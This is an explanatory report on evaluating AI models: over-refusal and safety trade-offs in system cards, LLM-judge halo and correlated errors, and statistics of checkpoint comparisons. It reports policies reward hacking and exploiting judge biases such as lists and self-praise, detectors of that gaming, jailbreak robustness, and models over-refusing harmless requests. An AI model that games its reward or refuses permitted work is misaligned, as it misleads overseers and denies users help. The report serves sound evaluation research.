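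Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, showed the same pattern on cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to Anthropic, it refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Greater safety doesn't always require more over-refusal, however. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, combined high rates of harmless responses with some of the lowest over-refusal of any recent model.

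The next Opus model was more permissive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, says the model rarely over-refuses and gives harmless responses slightly less often than Opus 5. As an agent, it helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and it refused malicious requests least often. If Anthropic had reported only how often it helped with legitimate tasks, Opus 5.5 would have looked like a clear improvement.

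Results on harmful requests also need to be broken down by topic. Anthropic says single requests about illegal substances account for most of the decline in harmless responses. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations.

Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* makes the size of a trade harder to judge because it gives changes from Gemini 3 Pro instead of absolute scores. Text safety changed by +0.10%, with the note "non-egregious," a term that usually describes violations. The card marks improvements in green and regressions in red, so a reader who copies the number without its color could mistake its direction. The summary describes unjustified refusals as low. A tenth of a percentage point is small in either direction, but its importance depends on whether the previous failure rate was 0.2% or 10%.

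OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, is much more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). A model could become more robust by refusing more requests of every kind, so this result should be reported with the model's refusal rate on harmless requests. OpenAI later revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which of its alignment evaluations it had constructed after training, which helps readers judge how independent those tests are. In the same revision, OpenAI warns that not observing failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

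### Scores near the ceiling and changing tests

When scores are close to 100%, small differences can be due to chance or can hide large relative changes. If Anthropic had tested Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 on 10,000 independent harmless requests each, the increase in over-refusal from 0.13% to 0.23% would be only 1.7 standard errors. With 100,000 requests each, it would be 5.3 standard errors. Readers therefore need the number of prompts or a margin of error to know whether over-refusal increased.

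*Section 8*, an outside summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests, 1.4 percentage points less than Opus 4.6. This small drop nearly tripled the failure rate, from about 0.8% to 2.2%.

Anthropic had also changed the tests, adding a category for illegal and controlled substances. If the score for Opus 4.6 came from the older tests, the new category could explain the whole drop. If a tenth of the prompts were in that category, failing about 15% of them would produce the drop by itself. The comparison would be sound if Anthropic had rerun Opus 4.6 on the new tests.

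Developers have good reason to replace tests that models almost always pass, because harder prompts can reveal differences that the old ones missed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, introduced harder tests of the model's safeguards. But scores on new prompts cannot be compared directly with scores on the old ones. A developer can preserve the comparison by running the old and new models on both sets of prompts and reporting the results separately.

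### Refusals that didn't come from training

A system card can report low over-refusal for a model that often turns away legitimate users. In June 2026, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal rates for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on benign prompts related to its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. But according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of tasks.

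These results cover different requests, so they don't contradict each other. The outside tests also measured the whole product, which could switch to the older Claude Opus 4.8 when it flagged a request. Vals AI published one set of scores that included Opus 4.8's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. A blended score would have hidden how often Fable 5 itself declined to answer.

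Developers can change such safeguards without retraining the model. Constantin (August 2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocks by about 85%, so that it would block fewer harmless ones. The model still blocked dual-use requests in fields such as virology and toxicology. The size of the reduction doesn't show how much it reduced safety. If 90 of every 100 blocks had been mistakes, removing 85 could have left all ten correct blocks in place or removed every one of them.

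Anthropic openly accepted more false alarms for Opus 5.5, choosing a temporarily wider safety margin against cybersecurity jailbreaks while it worked to reduce its classifiers' false-positive rate. It made this trade-off in the safeguards, not in the training reward. The agent tests of Opus 5.5 left out the additional safeguards that Anthropic uses in production, which makes the tests more useful for studying the model's training but less representative of what users encounter.

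Bad answers can also go unnoticed when the refusal rate is low. Anthropic found that the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and largely corrected this by changing the system prompt on its own website. Testing the same trained model through the website and without that prompt could therefore give different results.

Even complete and comparable refusal rates wouldn't show which reward produced a model's behavior. More cautious training examples, a larger safety reward, or a smaller helpfulness reward could each raise both refusal rates. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart without the training records or a comparison run. They can rule out the reward as the cause of a difference between two products that share a model, as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that the two differ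 only in their safeguards, which are more permissive in Mythos, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. If Fable consistently refuses a request that Mythos answers, the safeguards are the cause.

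## Tests of the measurements themselves

Separate scores are useful only if each one measures its own quality. A judge's favorable overall impression of a response may raise all of its scores, which psychologists call the halo effect. This can hide the trade-offs a developer is looking for. Suppose that, for the model whose helpfulness fell by 0.08 while its safety rose by 0.30, each recorded score reflects four-fifths of its own quality and one-fifth of the other. The recorded change in helpfulness is 0.8 × (−0.08) + 0.2 × 0.30 = −0.004, and the recorded change in safety is +0.224, so the model appears to have become safer with almost no loss of helpfulness.

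### Scores that leak into one another

A correlation between two scores doesn't prove halo, since a well-organized essay is often well argued too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, therefore measures residual halo, the overlap between scores that remains after adjusting for the essays' estimated quality. On one set of essays, the model judges had a median residual halo of 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters. On another, the judges' median was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59 for the humans. These figures reversed the paper's pre-registered comparison, which was made before the judges had rated those essays trait by trait. They also depend on how the adjustment is made. When the researchers calibrated the same human raters without the judges, the humans' residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.26, so halo figures from different studies aren't comparable.

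*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares ratings of summaries on coherence, relevance, consistency and fluency. It uses a statistic that equals 1 when two criteria always get the same score and 0 when they match only by chance. For expert ratings, the statistic was 0.52 for coherence and relevance, 0.43 for consistency and fluency, and slightly negative for every other pair. Crowdworkers gave each summary nearly the same score on all four criteria. Two model judges separated the criteria about as sharply as the experts did, but grouped them differently. A judge can therefore give distinct scores that don't match the distinctions the designers intended.

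Editing the response is a more direct test. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes adding a feature that is irrelevant to the named criterion and checking whether the score changes. A developer can also change one quality of the response and record every score. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) did this with research papers scored by a model reviewer. The table gives the average change in each score. The first three scores run from 1 to 4 and the overall rating from 1 to 10.

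| Altered aspect | Contribution | Soundness | Presentation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Soundness | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Presentation | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

Damaging a paper's soundness didn't change its soundness score, but it slightly lowered the scores for contribution and overall quality. Someone relying on the separate scores would have either missed the problem or looked for it in the wrong place. The edits may have been too subtle to deserve a lower score, so a developer who runs this test should check that a human expert can spot the damage.

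An evaluator can also change the criterion and keep the response the same. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 HealthBench conversations and reversed the meaning of each criterion, which should have reversed the verdict. The judge changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one model's responses and 32.2% for another's. A language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may not have been exact opposites, so a response could fail both versions. Even so, such low rates suggest that the judge often relied on a general impression of the answer.

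### One call or one per criterion

Checking a whole rubric in one call takes less compute than making a separate call for each criterion, but it gives the scores another way to influence each other. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared the two methods on the same HealthBench responses. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the methods agreed on 88.7% of the criteria, but only 36% of the responses got the same verdict on every criterion. Repeated runs of the same method agreed at least 98% of the time, so random variation explains little of the difference. With a small Llama judge, the methods agreed on 73.3% of the criteria, and only 8% of the responses got the same verdict on every criterion.

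Changing only the order of the criteria reversed some verdicts, and the changed verdicts were spread across many responses. If each verdict had an independent 11.3% chance of changing, a response with ten criteria, the most the test allowed, would keep all its verdicts 30% of the time.

Stable verdicts can still be wrong, so Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared both methods with the majority vote of three stronger models. Using a single call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings but had little effect on the performance of policies trained with the verdicts. The extra calls may therefore be easier to justify for diagnosis than for training. A reward adds up many verdicts, so some errors cancel, but someone investigating a fall in one component relies on that component's verdicts alone.

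Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that reading the whole rubric at once cut the cost by about 45% for two judges and 18% for a third.

Putting several responses in one call causes a similar problem. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) asked small models to grade 2,000 items in batches of 25, then shuffled the items into different batches. On two of three tasks, 11% to 22% of the decisions changed, even though overall accuracy was close to that of grading each item alone. The average can therefore look reliable when comparisons of individual prompts are not. A majority vote over nine orderings of each batch removed less than half of the changes. Xie and Alanwar recommend grading ambiguous items one at a time.

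### Evaluators that fail together

A second judge is a good check only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two judges each get 20% of yes-or-no verdicts wrong. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of items, and 5.9% of their shared verdicts are wrong. If the second judge repeats 80% of the first one's errors, they agree on 92% of items, and 17.4% of their shared verdicts are wrong. The higher agreement makes the judges look more reliable, but their shared verdicts are wrong almost as often as a single judge's.

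Researchers encountered this problem when they combined several reward models to try to prevent reward hacking. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. Optimizing a policy for the lowest of the five scores, with a small KL penalty, kept it from getting worse as measured by a larger reward model that stood in for human judgment. They note that the lowest score is protective as long as at least one model doesn't overestimate the response.

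Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found cases in which every reward model overestimated. They pretrained five language models with different seeds and built a reward model on each using human preferences. On a summarization task, combining the five gave a win rate of 90%, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. But after training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. All five reward models gave higher scores to answers with lists, so the problem did not show in their scores. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) has since proved that averaging reward models with a common bias leads to a policy that follows the bias.

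Eisenstein and colleagues also compared two evaluators of the finished policies, only one of which was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. The evaluator that wasn't trained on that data found more reward hacking. Similarly, in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the judge from the same family as the training judge found the smallest loss of appropriateness.

Judges with different designs can still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers, against three ordinary language-model judges. On the 84 verdicts where Jev was most confident but disagreed with the human label, the other judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Some of these may not be errors by the judges. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items rated by several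 people, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed.

The same ambiguity affects reward models. In *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025), a reward model disagreed with the human preference in 26% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo, using its own labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, agreed with the humans on 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with them both before and after training on the dataset, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with them both times. The two models may share a bias, or the human labels may be unreliable on those pairs.

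Human labels are also an imperfect standard. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, matched 67.4% of the human votes in a well-known benchmark using only the surface form of the answers. A judge could therefore agree with people fairly often without assessing the quality in question. Chen and colleagues require a valid judge's verdict to stay the same after edits that don't affect that quality and to change after small edits that do.

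To know how often a judge is wrong on a criterion, a developer needs correct labels for it. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly passes and wrongly fails each line of a checklist. Consistency between the lines can't replace these error rates, because it depends partly on the responses being scored.

### Evaluators that disagree

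Disagreement between evaluators can expose a faulty measure, but it can also be noise. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) classifies changes between checkpoints by the direction scores move. If the learned reward rises and an outside judge's score falls, the change counts as reward hacking. If both fall, it counts as collapse. If two outside judges' scores move in opposite directions, it counts as evaluator gaming.

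The experiments used small, GPT-2-scale policies and two judges that rated helpfulness from 1 to 10. The judges' average scores moved in opposite directions in 14 of 31 changes between checkpoints. Only one of the 14 remained when Abahana ignored changes of up to 0.1 points, so most of the apparent disagreement came from tiny shifts in the averages. On individual prompts, the judges' scores moved in opposite directions in 75 of 1,920 cases, with or without the 0.1-point tolerance.

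Prompt-level counts also need a chance baseline. In the run with the most reward hacking, Abahana counted 120 cases in which both the reward and the judge's score changed. In 37 of them, the reward rose while the judge's score fell. Overall, the reward rose in 63 of the 120 cases and the judge's score fell in 64, so about 34 cases would show both by chance if the two changed independently. The count alone is therefore weak evidence that the policy was exploiting the reward.

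Some disagreements between judges are much too large to be noise. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the two judges favored opposite models on the science answers. An average of their preferences would describe neither judge's view, so the developer has to decide what the answers should be like or ask the people who will use them.

### Planting a known bias

Researchers can test whether a measurement detects gaming by creating a case where they know the answer. Wang and colleagues built CHERRL, a training environment that adds a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's score whenever a response shows a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They log the score with and without the bonus. They consider gaming to have begun when the gap between the two scores exceeds a threshold and the feature is common among high-scoring responses. They repeat this with 12 pairs of thresholds and use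 the most common starting step as the reference.

The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to find a feature sooner if the feature already appeared more often in good responses. This kind of gaming is probably also harder to notice, because the feature and quality increase together at first.

Wang and colleagues then gave several detectors the responses and total scores from the six runs, but not the separate components. Their own detector, an AI agent that compares early and late responses, detected gaming in all six runs, and its estimates of when the gaming started were off by a total of 120 steps. Two monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the gaming in all three medical runs. Since gaming occurred in all six runs, this comparison can't show how often the detectors raise false alarms.

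The planted biases also revealed a weakness in Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark in which a judge compares answers to general questions. A model trained on instruction-following tasks without a bias scored 33.3 on a test of that skill, while one trained with a bias toward self-praise scored 23.7. On Arena-Hard, the self-praising model scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have kept the model that was worse at following instructions.

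A developer can run a similar test on a planned set of component scores by planting a bias in a short run and checking which scores change. A good result would be reassuring only about that kind of bias, since real judges have several at once. The score without the bonus also comes from a model judge, which has its own biases.

### False alarms and missed changes

A developer who watches more scores will get more false alarms. If 20 independent scores haven't really changed, and the developer tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Repeating this at ten checkpoints makes 200 tests, which would produce about ten false alarms on average.

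The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 scores, each has to pass at 0.25%, and the chance of any false alarm falls to just under 5%. Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real changes. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first that fails. Rao and Callison-Burch found significant differences in 8 of 27 comparisons between Jev and the other judges, and 4 remained significant under Holm's method.

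Component scores are rarely independent. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports correlations of 0.45 to 0.74 between five rubric criteria and concludes that the criteria probably measure two or three underlying qualities. When scores are positively correlated, false alarms tend to occur together, so the chance of at least one is usually below 64%. Both corrections still work, but they are stricter than necessary.

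Sample size limits what any of these tests can detect. Suppose a model refuses 10% of harmless requests, and the developer tests each checkpoint on 500 new ones. The standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is

√(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 500) = 0.019

so a change of less than 1.96 × 0.019, or about 3.7 percentage points, is within noise. If the developer is also correcting for 20 scores, the limit rises to 5.7 points. A real increase of 3.7 points would pass the uncorrected test only about half the time. To catch an increase four times out of five, it has to be about 6 points.

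Using the same prompts at both checkpoints reduces noise because prompts that get the same result twice no longer contribute to it. Suppose the model newly refuses 25 of the 500 requests and newly answers 10, so the refusal rate rises from 10% to 13%. Only these 35 prompts affect the test. The standard error is √35 / 500, or 1.2 points, so the 3-point rise is 2.5 standard errors. With different prompts at each checkpoint, the same rise would be only 1.6 standard errors. Even the paired result would not be significant after correcting for 20 scores, but it would justify retesting over-refusal on new prompts.

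The number of verdicts can exaggerate the sample size. Checking 500 responses on ten criteria produces 5,000 verdicts, but verdicts on the same response tend to be correlated. If the average correlation is 0.3, the 5,000 verdicts carry about as much information as 1,350 independent ones. Rao and Callison-Burch account for this by resampling whole responses to estimate their margins of error.

Of the 19 comparisons without a significant difference, 8 were precise enough to show that the two judges were within 5 points of each other, and 11 were inconclusive. A developer who finds no significant fall in helpfulness should check whether the test could have detected a fall large enough to matter.

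### Dividing the blame

If the composite is a weighted sum, a developer can calculate exactly how much each component contributed to a change in it. No such formula exists for a held-out measure, and when rewards have overlapping effects, it is hard to determine how much each one contributed to a decline in that measure. For example, a developer might add rewards for brevity and plain formatting, both of which discourage the model from showing its work.

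| Rewards added | Held-out quality |
|---|---|
| None | 70 |
| Brevity | 62 |
| Formatting | 64 |
| Both | 60 |

Together, the brevity and formatting rewards lower the score by 10 points. Removing brevity from the run with both recovers 4 points, and then removing formatting recovers 6. In the opposite order, formatting recovers 2 and brevity 8. So the developer could attribute either 4 or 8 points of the loss to brevity, depending on which reward is removed first. Averaging over the two orders, a method known as the Shapley value, assigns 6 points to brevity and 4 to formatting. This splits the total fairly, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing either reward. It also requires a run for every combination of rewards, or 32 runs for five rewards.

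Logs from a single run have the same ambiguity. Suppose two criteria correlate with each other at 0.6, which is about the average among the consulting criteria. The first correlates with overall quality at 0.7 and the second at 0.6. Together they explain 54% of the variation in overall quality. Removing the first lowers this by 18 percentage points and removing the second lowers it by 5, although alone the first would explain 49% and the second 36%.

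Regression doesn't require choosing an order, because it estimates each feature's effect with the others held constant. Revel and colleagues used it to estimate how much each of 19 features changed a reward model's score, and found that harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than harmful text. They first removed any feature if the others could predict more than 80% of its variance, a common cutoff. Two criteria correlated at 0.74 share only 55% of their variance, so this check would keep both, even though their separate effects could be hard to estimate.

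Different models can also rank the importance of the same signals differently. Abahana trained two models to predict reward hacking from earlier measurements. They were about equally accurate, but KL divergence was the second most important signal in one and the seventh in the other.

A criterion can be worth keeping even if it correlates with another. Training can break a correlation found in ordinary responses, particularly if only one of the two criteria is in the reward. The consulting study also found that each of its correlated criteria added distinct information about whether a piece of work was acceptable.

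### Choosing checkpoints by the diagnostic

A measure left out of the reward can still become a target if the developer uses it to choose a checkpoint. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true over-refusal rate of 10%, and the developer tests each on 500 different prompts. The lowest of the ten measured rates will average about 7.9%. The chosen checkpoint looks better by luck, and its rate on new prompts should be about 10%.

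Rao and Callison-Burch chose a threshold for passing uncertain verdicts from Jev to a second judge. When they chose and tested the threshold on the same data, the combination appeared to beat the best single judge by 0.6 points on one dataset. When they chose it on half of the data and tested it on the other half, the combination trailed by 0.9 points. On another dataset, an apparent gain of 0.3 points became a loss of 0.7.

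Scoring on new prompts corrects for luck, but not for errors in the measure. Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to select the best of several responses. Each model scored its own selections higher than other reward models did, and the gap was larger when the other model had different pretraining. The selections partly reflected the selecting model's errors, which it would repeat on new prompts. Similarly, a developer who picks the checkpoint with the best helpfulness score favors checkpoints that the helpfulness judge overrates.

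*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* chose checkpoints by how consistent the judge's verdicts were when the criteria changed order, then measured consistency on separate test data to guard against a lucky choice. Because a judge could be perfectly consistent and still wrong, the paper also checked the judge's agreement with GPT-4.1.

The usual safeguard is to keep some measures out of both training and selection. Zhang and colleagues reserved GPT-OSS-120B for scoring the finished policies, but one of their training judges was a smaller model from the same family, so the two could share errors. The reserved measure must also cover the quality that declines, and OpenAI had no such measure for sycophancy before its GPT-4o update.

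A reserved measure loses some of its independence each time it influences a decision. If a developer rejects a checkpoint because of a poor result and tries the next one, the measure is now part of the selection process. Publishing the number of checkpoints tested would let readers judge how much of the final score might be due to luck. A developer who expects to test several checkpoints can also divide the reserved prompts in advance and use a new portion each time, though the smaller portions give a larger margin of error.
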